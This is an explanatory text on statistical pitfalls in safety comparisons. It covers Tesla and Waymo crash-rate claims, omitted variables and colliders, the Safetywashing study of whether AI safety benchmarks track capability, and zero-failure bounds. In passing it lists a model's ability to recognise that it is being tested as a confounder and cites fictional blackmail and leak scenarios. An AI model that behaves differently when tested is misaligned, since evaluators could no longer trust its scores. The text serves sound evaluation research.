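In January 2017 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported that Tesla's crash rate had dropped by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, the steering component of Autopilot. The figure covered crashes in which an airbag deployed, and it compared all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autosteer. Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland research firm, sued the government to get the data and re-analysed them in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

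NHTSA counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. Those are rates of 1.33 and 0.81 per million miles, a fall of 39%. But the records gave an exact mileage at installation for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars. For another 8,881, they had one reading from before installation and one from after, and NHTSA left out the miles driven between the two readings. The uncounted miles were overwhelmingly in cars with the fewest recorded miles before installation, so the "before" crash rate came out too high.

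The number of miles was wrong. This is a different fault from an omitted variable, and adjusting for road type would not have fixed it.

Among the 5,714 cars with exact mileage, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The re-analysis removes the support for the 40% fall, but it is weak evidence that Autosteer causes crashes. These cars were only 13% of the total and may have been unlike the rest, and the firm itself qualifies the finding with "if these data are to be believed". Its regression also gave the odd result that cars with more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash, possibly because a wrecked car stops accumulating miles.

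The firm also cites insurance research in which enabling Autopilot was associated with 13% fewer collision claims, but with no statistically significant difference in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

### The dispute over Full Self-Driving

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives on city streets as well as highways but still needs an attentive driver. Tesla executives have claimed it is up to ten times safer than a human driver.

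Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech and safety claims* found two main faults in the comparison. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, and the mismatch inflated the claim by a factor of three. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks recent safety features. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called the result misleading marketing. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla nevertheless showed figures of this kind to officials in Sweden and the Netherlands when seeking European approval.

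Only the age of the vehicles is an omitted variable. Comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes is a mismatch in what is being measured, like comparing two-year with three-year survival. Tesla says the federal data it chose are the closest match to its own definition of a major collision, but that the fairest comparison is between FSD and manual driving in its own cars.

In Tesla's highway data, cars using FSD travelled 8.9 million miles per major collision, 5.9 times the US average of 1.5 million. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features travelled 5 million. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) compares FSD with those Teslas instead, which reduces the ratio to 1.8 at most. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, doesn't trust even that figure, partly because owners who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers and may use it on easier miles.

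Tesla has since compared the two kinds of driving separately for each type of road. *Article 39*, its page of evidence for European regulators, reports 69% fewer major collisions with FSD on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collector roads and 40% fewer on local streets. These figures are much better evidence than one overall rate, because differences in road type, which explained most of Autopilot's advantage, can't explain much of FSD's. Tesla acknowledges that the figures aren't adjusted for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres, all of which may affect when drivers switch FSD on. It describes the results as associations, not the causal estimates a randomised experiment would give.

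Leaving out road type can also make the software look worse than it is. Motorhead (2026) argues in the newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that FSD's record is getting worse, and reports that the non-highway share of its miles rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If crashes are three times as frequent per mile off highways, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if the software drove as well as before.

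### How researchers build a benchmark for Waymo

Waymo runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel, so no driver can take over at a difficult moment or save the system for easy roads. But its passenger service has no manual miles to compare with, and researchers have to build a benchmark from other people's driving. In Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, a team of Waymo employees explains how to do this with public data. They match the human figures to Waymo's in five respects:

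- **Unit.** A company's rate counts how often its cars crash, so the human rate must count vehicles too. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles. Counting crashes instead of vehicles understates the human rate, and several published studies did so.
- **Place.** In San Francisco, 5.82 vehicles per million miles were in a crash with an injury, compared with 1.76 nationally.
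- **Road.** Waymo's public service didn't use highways at the time. The national rate of police-reported crashes was 19% higher on surface streets than on all roads together.
- **Vehicle.** The benchmark leaves out heavy trucks and motorcycles.
- **Reporting.** Operators of driverless cars have to report any damage, while an estimated 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.

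Most of these mistakes make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where Waymo operates, so a careless comparison would be biased against Waymo. Some corrections are less reliable than others. The national benchmark for crashes with any damage was 8.94 or 19.8 crashed vehicles per million miles, depending on which published estimate of unreported crashes Scanlon and colleagues used. They therefore recommend comparing serious crashes, which rarely go unreported.

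Waymo performs better than the human benchmarks in the matched comparisons. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) later extended their work to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo itself reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82% fewer with an airbag deployment over about 271 million miles up to June 2026.

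*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes one of these studies, which took vehicle age into account when comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. Waymo's property-damage claims were 88% lower and its injury claims 92% lower than for all drivers, and 86% and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. Vehicle age therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage, though it is a serious objection to Tesla's comparison with the US average.

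Scanlon and colleagues adjusted only for place, road and vehicle because the public mileage data recorded nothing else, so other variables, such as weather and time of day, may still matter. Waymo employees produced much of this research. Only a very strong unmeasured factor could explain a reduction of 80% or more, but a fair estimate could be somewhat smaller or larger.

### Checking for a missing variable

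Random assignment is the most reliable protection against omitted variables. If a company gives a random half of its users a new version of an assistant and leaves the rest on the old one, the two groups will differ only by chance. In the bias formula, p₁ − p₀ is then close to zero for every variable, including those nobody has thought of. When random assignment isn't possible, analysts can use several weaker methods.

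Stratification means dividing the data into groups of similar cases and comparing results within each group. In the invented example, the crash rate on freeways is 0.2 per million miles both with and without the aid, and on other roads it is 0.8 in both cases, so the apparent benefit disappears. But only 5% of aided miles are off freeways, so the analyst may have very few crashes to work with there. Broad groups can also hide differences, since "local streets" includes both a quiet cul-de-sac and a road past a school.

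Matching applies the same idea to several variables at once. A company comparing misuse of two assistants could pair each conversation on one with a conversation on the other that has the same language, topic and account age. Like stratification, matching only accounts for variables that someone has recorded.

A negative control, which tests for an effect where there shouldn't be one, can reveal bias from unrecorded variables. Lisa Jackson and colleagues used one in a 2006 study of flu vaccination among older Americans. Vaccinated people were 44% less likely to die during the flu season, but they were also 61% less likely to die before it began, when the vaccine couldn't yet have protected them from flu. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated.

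The same check would work for an AI safeguard. Suppose an assistant with a new chemical-weapons filter produces fewer dangerous answers than one without it. The filter shouldn't affect how often the assistant writes racist jokes. If those are rarer too, the two assistants probably have different users. If the jokes are equally common, that is evidence only against omitted variables that would affect both kinds of failure.

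#### How strong would the missing variable have to be?

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an omitted variable would have to be to explain a result. For example, differences in driving conditions could produce Tesla's 40% reduction in crashes on local streets. Suppose that driving in the dark, in rain or in heavy traffic is four times as dangerous as other driving, and makes up 10% of FSD miles but 40% of manual ones. The relative crash rates would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 for FSD and 0.6 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 for manual driving, so FSD would appear to prevent 41% of crashes even if it had no effect. The 69% reduction on arterial roads is harder to explain this way. Even if drivers never used FSD in difficult conditions, and 40% of manual miles were difficult, those conditions would have to be about 6.6 times as dangerous as others.

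Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a general version of this calculation for linear regression in *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (2020). Their robustness value measures how strongly an omitted variable would have to be related both to the grouping (such as aid on or off) and to the outcome to bring the estimated effect down to zero. They express this strength as the share of the variation in each that the omitted variable explains, after allowing for the variables already in the regression. The formula is

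RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √df.

Here t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities in the regression. A result with t = 3 and 100 degrees of freedom has f = 0.3 and a robustness value of about 26%. This means that an omitted variable that explained 26% of the remaining variation in both the grouping and the outcome would be just strong enough to account for the whole effect.

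With t = 3 and 10,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is about 3%. Both results are equally statistically significant, but a much weaker omitted variable could explain the larger study's result. This is a particular danger with AI usage data, where companies can analyse millions of conversations, so nearly every difference is statistically significant.

The robustness value doesn't show whether such a variable exists. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing the hypothetical variable with measured ones. Suppose road type explains 30% of the variation in both the treatment and the outcome, and the robustness value is 3%. An unrecorded variable a tenth as strong as road type would then be enough to explain the result, and it would be hard to be confident that none exists.

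#### What RESET can detect

The economist James Ramsey published the RESET test, short for regression specification error test, in 1969. It looks for the wrong functional form. Take the earlier example of an analyst who fits a straight line to the refusal rates of thirty AI models by size. The test has three steps:

1. Fit the line and calculate the refusal rate it predicts for each model.
2. Fit the regression again, adding the squares and cubes of those predictions as extra variables.
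3. Test whether the added terms improve the fit by more than chance would.

If refusal rises with size and then levels off, a straight line predicts too much refusal at both ends and too little in the middle. The squared predictions capture that curve, so the test will detect it with enough data.

But if larger models are steadily more likely to run behind a filter that the analyst left out of the regression, refusal still rises in a straight line with size. There is no curve for the test to detect, so the regression will usually pass, even if the filter accounts for the whole estimated effect of size. The test can't be run on the invented driving example, because the regression there makes only two predictions, 0.23 and 0.53, and squaring them adds no information beyond the on/off variable.

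The statistics program Stata runs RESET under the command "ovtest", for omitted-variable test. Jeffrey Wooldridge's textbook *Introductory Econometrics* warns against interpreting RESET as a test for omitted variables. A failed test is a good reason to look for a curve or a missing interaction, but a regression can pass and still lack a variable it needs.

### When adding a control makes things worse

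It might seem safest to adjust for everything on record, but some controls introduce errors of their own.

A mediator is a variable through which an effect operates. If a driving aid works entirely by stopping people from speeding, an analyst who compares aided and unaided cars travelling at the same speed will find no benefit, because holding speed fixed removes the aid's only effect. Road type could be a mediator in the Autopilot data if owners chose freeways because the car would do the steering there. Part of the 43% would then be a real benefit of Autopilot, and Goodall's adjustment would wrongly remove it. This probably doesn't matter much, because Autopilot was mainly for freeways and people usually choose a road by where they're going.

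A collider is a variable that two other variables affect, and adjusting for it can make those two look related when they aren't. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations with an assistant, 100 include a jailbreak attempt by the user. The assistant gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, with or without an attempt. The company's software sends a conversation to human reviewers if it contains a jailbreak attempt or a harmful answer.

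| | All conversations | Conversations that reviewers see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak attempt | 10 harmful of 100 (10%) | 10 harmful of 100 (10%) |
| No attempt | 90 harmful of 900 (10%) | 90 harmful of 90 (100%) |

If we study only the reviewed conversations, jailbreak attempts appear to make the assistant far safer. An analyst can make this mistake without adding a control to a regression, by using a data set that somebody has already filtered.

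Crash records also leave out trips without a crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars. This helps show which kinds of crash remain, but a larger share doesn't mean a higher rate. If intersection crashes fall from 60 to 10 and rear-end crashes from 40 to 20 over the same distance, the share of rear-end crashes rises from 40% to 67% even though their number halves.

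No statistical test can show which variables need adjustment, so the analyst has to know what causes what. A useful rule is to adjust for variables settled before the driver switched the aid on, such as the weather, and to be wary of adjusting for anything that happened later.

### Likely omitted variables in AI comparisons

AI testers have an advantage over road-safety researchers because they can give two models exactly the same prompts. Prompt difficulty then can't bias the comparison as road type did for Autopilot. The results can still differ because of how testers or developers set up each system and, once the systems are in public use, because of who uses them.

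| Variable | How it can mislead | Fairer comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards outside the model | A filter stops harmful prompts and the model gets the credit. | Run both models without filters, or both products as customers get them. |
| Tool access | An agent that has no permission to delete files can't delete the wrong ones. | Give both agents the same tools and permissions. |
| Reasoning budget | A model with more room to reason before it answers may notice a disguised request that it would otherwise miss. | Set the same limit for both, or report results at several limits. |
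| User mix | An assistant for accountants will have fewer incidents than one open to everybody. | Compare users with similar accounts and purposes. |
| Test language | A model tested mostly in English avoids the languages in which it fails more. | Report each language separately, or weight them identically. |

General capability belongs on the list too, and so does a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

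The bias formula works for these variables as it does for roads. Suppose two assistants are equally safe, and each fails on 4% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Swahili. One developer tests with 90% English requests and 10% Swahili, and the other with 50% of each. The first developer reports a failure rate of 5.6% and the second reports 12%. The difference of 6.4 percentage points is the effect of language (16 points) multiplied by the difference in the share of Swahili requests (0.40).

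Whether a variable counts as omitted depends on the claim. A hospital buying an assistant wants to know how the whole product behaves, so the filter belongs in the comparison. A researcher who claims that a new training method made the model safer has to separate the method's effect from the filter's. Since Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, any difference in their refusal rates would be evidence about those safeguards, not about the model's training.

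The amount a model reasons can be either an omitted variable or a mediator. If testers let one model reason for ten times as long as another, the extra reasoning is an omitted variable, and they should give both the same limit. But if both models have the same limit and one has been trained by its developer to think for longer about suspicious requests, the longer reasoning is a mediator, the means by which the training improves the result. Forcing both models to reason for the same length of time would then hide a real improvement.

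## Do safety scores only follow general capability?

Newer AI models usually read, reason and recall facts better than older ones, and many also get higher safety scores. If a developer credits its safety work for a higher score, general capability may be an omitted variable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains, and it proposes a way to identify the safety benchmarks that make this easy.

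### How the test works

Ren and colleagues studied 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which had only learned to predict text. Their test has four steps:

1. Run every model on 12 capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Rescale each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Combine each model's 12 rescaled scores (z) into a single capability score, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂. Choose the weights, whose squares must add up to 1, so that the total varies as much as possible from model to model.
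3. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.
4. Rank the models by capability and by safety, and correlate the two rankings.

Statisticians call the total in step 2 the first principal component. Among the chat models it captured 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks, so one number summarises them fairly well. With equal weights, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Actual scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

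Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The table gives the study's main results for chat models.

| Safety area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 0.79; 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
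| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.81 |
| Oversight of work that people can't easily check | GPQA; QuALITY | 0.78; 0.89 |
| Coping with misleading or altered text | ANLI; AdvGLUE | 0.82; 0.66 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs; Discrim-Eval | 0.29; 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | HarmBench with three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not flattering the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
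| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks follow capability closely. A developer could raise its scores on these just by training a larger model. Training compute predicted many of the scores about as well as the capability score did.

WMDP's negative correlation with capability follows almost directly from how it is scored. The benchmark consists of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Ren and colleagues reversed the score so that wrong answers count as safe. More capable models know more, so they score worse. Nobody could use this benchmark to present a more capable model as safer, but its scores depend on capability as much as TruthfulQA's do.

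The "around half" figure also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that other researchers use to measure capability. It is on the safety list because its creators hoped it would help people study how to supervise models that know more than their supervisors.

### When a metric has capability built into it

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Ren and colleagues compared two metrics for it on the same questions. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, correlated with accuracy at 0.96. The root-mean-square calibration error correlated with it at only 0.20. (They reversed both so that higher meant better calibrated.)

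The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose model E gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model F gives every answer 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so it is overconfident. Its score is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Lower scores are better, so model F ranks first despite its overconfidence, because it is right more often.

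It still works for comparing two calibration methods on one model if neither changes the model's accuracy. Ren and colleagues object to using it to compare different models, where differences in accuracy outweigh differences in calibration.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. Even with 26 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.7. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an accompanying post by the same researchers, warns that the correlations may change as models improve. It notes that TruthfulQA scores seemed to follow scale less closely among weaker models.

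Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Safety, or Just Capability?* on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, then extended part of it to 41. Their capability score averages GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Outcome | Correlation with capability, first set | Larger set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing retail tasks | 0.60 | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
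| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Capability predicted whether a model would complete its work, but did not consistently predict whether it would behave safely. The differences between the two sets could be due to chance. Among models with similar capability scores, safety differed between developers. This suggests that what developers do besides raising capability affects safety, but the finding is tentative because there were so few models from each developer.

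The study also shows that a small sample can easily mislead. In R-Judge, one of its benchmarks, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that models correctly judged safe correlated with MMLU at 0.85 among the first nine models but at 0.16 among 20. Whether R-Judge follows capability also depends on the metric, since accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated with MMLU at 0.71 on the same 20 models.

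Other recent results point to a weak link between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents take unsafe actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, which *Safetywashing* counts as a safety benchmark). *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 recent models on human-rights scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the harm score, where higher is safer. Two Gemini models scored about 0.6 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but at most 0.11 higher on safety.

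These studies don't contradict *Safetywashing*, because they measure unsafe actions, compliance and harm, while most of the high correlations in that paper come from tests of knowledge and comprehension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly models refuse requests, so there is no reason to expect the same answer for every aspect of safety.

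### Removing capability from a correlation

Suppose an analyst compares 30 models and finds a correlation of 0.80 between safety score and release date, with newer models scoring higher. But safety scores also correlate with capability at 0.85, and capability correlates with release date at 0.90. A partial correlation estimates how strongly safety scores and release date would still correlate among equally capable models.

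The analyst predicts each model's safety score from its capability, using a straight line, and keeps the prediction error. They do the same for release date, then correlate the two sets of errors. If S is safety, D is date and C is capability, the result is

(r_SD − r_SC × r_DC) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_DC²)).

With these numbers, the partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.85 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.7225)(1 − 0.81)) = 0.035 / 0.230, or about 0.15. Newer models are only slightly safer than older ones of the same capability, so most of the apparent progress over time disappears.

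The partial correlation of 0.15 is sensitive to small changes in the correlation between safety and capability. It would be 0.31 if that correlation were 0.80 instead of 0.85, and zero if it were 0.89. With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the analyst can't rule out substantial progress.

A noisy measure of capability can also make safety seem to improve separately from capability when it doesn't. Suppose safety and release date each correlate with true capability at 0.90 and have no other connection. They will then correlate with each other at 0.81, and controlling for true capability will reduce that correlation to zero. But if the analyst has only a noisy capability score, which correlates with safety and date at 0.805 each, the partial correlation is (0.81 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648), or 0.46, instead of zero.

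Wang and colleagues used the rank version of this method. After controlling for capability, they found a correlation of 0.72 between the jailbreak test and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Both count compliance with harmful requests, so this is good evidence that they share something beyond capability, but not that either measures safety in general. Capability may still account for part of the correlation, because MMLU and GPQA, which were used to measure it, test knowledge rather than skill at using tools.

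*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that higher MMLU scores went with lower attack success across ten models and ten languages (a correlation of −0.47). When the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation fell to −0.03. A model that did better on MMLU in Spanish than those averages would predict was not unusually safe in Spanish. However, most differences in capability are between models, so subtracting each model's average may also have removed a real effect.

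### Separating a model's size from its abilities

A general capability score may mostly reflect how large a model is. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate a model's size from the particular things it can do. The data are the results of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that includes spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Kearns compares three approaches:

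- **A plain factor model** estimates a few hidden abilities from the scores alone and allows each benchmark its own errors. It ignores model size.
- **An observational scaling law** uses principal components as the abilities and predicts scores on new tasks from them. It makes no allowance for errors peculiar to one benchmark, such as confusing instructions.
- **Kearns's structured capabilities model** assumes that size affects the abilities and the abilities affect the scores, with room for error.

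The structured model can be written as two equations:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score = sum of (loading × ability) + error.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The remainder is the part of an ability that size doesn't predict. Kearns also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for an S-shaped relationship, in which scores rise slowly, then quickly, then level off.

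In the plain factor model with untransformed scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and it rose with size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the 72% factor as a stand-in for size. But a plain factor model with the transformed scores gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) without any information about size, so the S-shaped curve, not the size variable, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

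Adding size improved two standard measures that reward close fit and penalise complexity, but the plain factor model was slightly better on measures of fit alone.

To compare the structured model with scaling laws, Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted the best fifth of its scores from the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the observational scaling law and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task. Kearns's approach is a reasonable way to set up the problem, but these results don't establish that it predicts better than observational scaling laws.

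Kearns tests no safety benchmarks and makes no causal claim. An evaluator could add refusal scores and look for models that refuse more than their size predicts. But better training data can make a small model more capable than a larger one, so the difference between actual and predicted refusal scores would reflect that gain in capability as well as any safety work.

### What a high or low correlation means

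Ren and colleagues argue that capability will improve anyway, because developers have strong reasons to improve it. They say safety researchers should therefore work on problems that greater capability won't solve, and developers should claim a safety advance only if safety has improved more than it would have from capability alone, which they call differential safety progress. On this view, a score that rises whenever a developer spends more on computing is not evidence of distinct safety work.

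The opposing argument is that capability can itself make a model behave more safely. A model that is better at interpreting a short story may detect that the story disguises a request for a phishing email. In that case, capability is a mediator, and adjusting for it discards a real improvement in safety. Ren and colleagues partly accept this argument, saying that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents.

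A high correlation could be the result of successful safety research. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* describes the ideal as finding training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If every developer adopted such a technique, safety would rise with capability and the test would flag the benchmark. Ren and colleagues would then tell researchers to move on to other problems. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't mean the technique contributed nothing.

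*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* describes a related dispute about how safety research advances. One view is that some dangers and some safety methods appear only in the most advanced models, and the other is that researchers can make major advances with weaker ones. Correlations between the scores of finished models can't settle this dispute, because they don't show how researchers discovered the safety methods.

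A reader of the *Bitter Lesson* post raised a more technical objection. The correlation measures how consistently a safety score follows capability, but not how much the score changes, which is the slope. If scores on a benchmark rise from 90.0% to 90.4% between the weakest and strongest models, the correlation could be nearly perfect even though the gain is too small for any developer to advertise. Anyone worried about safetywashing should therefore report the slope as well.

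A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A score that counts responses containing the word "hibiscus" would probably have almost no such correlation. Noise also lowers correlations, so a badly made test can appear independent of capability.

Capability can also have opposite effects on the same score. It may help a model recognise a harmful task, but it also helps the model complete one. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on it, Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest, and it was also one of the weakest on GPQA. Incompetence may have contributed to its safety score but can't fully explain it, because the weakest model on GPQA did much worse on AgentHarm.

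### How safe is the system, and what did the safety method add?

As with a filter, whether to adjust for capability depends on the claim. Suppose a company replaces an older model with a more capable one and introduces new safety training at the same time. It tests all four combinations on the same harmful requests and gets these failure rates:

| | Old safety training | New safety training |
| --- | --- | --- |
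| Older model | 10% | 8% |
| More capable model | 5% | 4% |

Customers have gone from a system that fails on 10% of these requests to one that fails on 4%. A hospital deciding whether to use the new system should look at the unadjusted 4%, because the hospital gets the capability along with the training.

If the company says that its new safety training cut failures from 10% to 4%, the claim is false. The training lowered the rate from 5% to 4% on the more capable model, and the company would have got most of the improvement without it. The training still prevented a fifth of the failures on both models, but a correlation between capability and safety scores across the industry wouldn't show that.

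Usually only the company can run all four tests, since outsiders seldom have access to the model without its safety training. Ren and colleagues also doubt that researchers would keep to a rule of comparing methods on the same model, because such rules have been dropped before when a benchmark became popular. They prefer metrics designed to exclude capability, as the root-mean-square calibration error largely does.

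In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect 1.00, entirely because moderation software blocked the prompts before they reached the models. These scores are evidence about the two services, not about either model's safety training or capability.

Greater capability can also make failures rarer but worse. Ren and colleagues point out that greater capability can make a model both more truthful and more useful to someone building a weapon. If a new model fails half as often as the old one, but each failure does three times as much damage, the expected harm from the same number of requests rises by 50%.

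## What does a test with few or no failures rule out?

Rare failures can do more harm than common ones, and a test of ordinary size may not include any. Suppose the company improves its assistant, tests it on 1,000 harmful requests and gets 1,000 refusals. The true failure rate may still be above 0%. An assistant that fails on one request in 2,000 would refuse all 1,000 about 61% of the time.

### The rule of three

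Let p be the chance that the assistant fails on a request picked at random. If the requests are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in 1,000 test requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. That allows up to 3,000 failures in a million similar requests, though the true number could be zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.3% or higher, a test of this size would show no failures at most 5% of the time.

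The same reasoning gives bounds for tests with a few failures.

| Failures in 1,000 requests | 95% upper bound | Failures per million at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1.05% | 10,500 |

A developer that reports no failures therefore has only slightly better evidence than one that reports a single failure. Showing that a failure rate is very low requires a very large test. For example, the company would need about three million requests without a failure to show that the assistant fails on fewer than one request in a million.

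Drug-safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such side effects look more common than they are. A test of 30 requests with no failures gives an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, mainly because the test is so small.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that readers of a trial that found no serious side effects should ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. In an AI test, the number of requests doesn't show how reliably the judge detects failures. If the judge misses half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean results doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

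### How clustered items shrink a test

The bound, like the interval around the company's earlier 92% score, covers only the kinds of requests that the testers sampled. Yu and colleagues recommend calling benchmark results "observed frequencies" instead of probabilities, because readers may assume that a probability applies outside the test.

Requests also have to be independent, and benchmark items often come in groups. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, which made 7,725 prompts. (It refused to paraphrase four others about biosecurity, so the set has a gap where failures could be especially serious.)

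Suppose a model passed all 7,725. If the prompts were independent, the bound would be 0.04%. If the model always treated the 25 versions of a request alike, the testers would have only 309 separate results, and the bound would be 1%. For cases in between, statisticians use an approximate effective sample size,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.5, the 7,725 prompts are worth about 594 independent ones, and the bound is 0.5%.

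Angell and colleagues found that a model can respond very differently to paraphrases of the same question. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the chance was 19% for one paraphrase. Paraphrases therefore add some information, but a test with no failures can't show how much, because ρ can't be estimated when every result is the same. Testers can use ρ from an earlier model that sometimes failed or, to be cautious, count each group of paraphrases as one item.

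### The RAND calculation for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of getting through a mile without a death, the number of death-free miles needed for confidence C is

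n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C = 95%, n is about 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

If the cars did kill people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show a rate below the human one. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish, before cars go on sale, that they are safe from fatal crashes.

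Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to the RAND figure. But the calculation applies only if nobody was killed and the cars and their surroundings stayed the same throughout. A software update can make the earlier miles less relevant, just as changing a language model after its safety test can make the test result less relevant.

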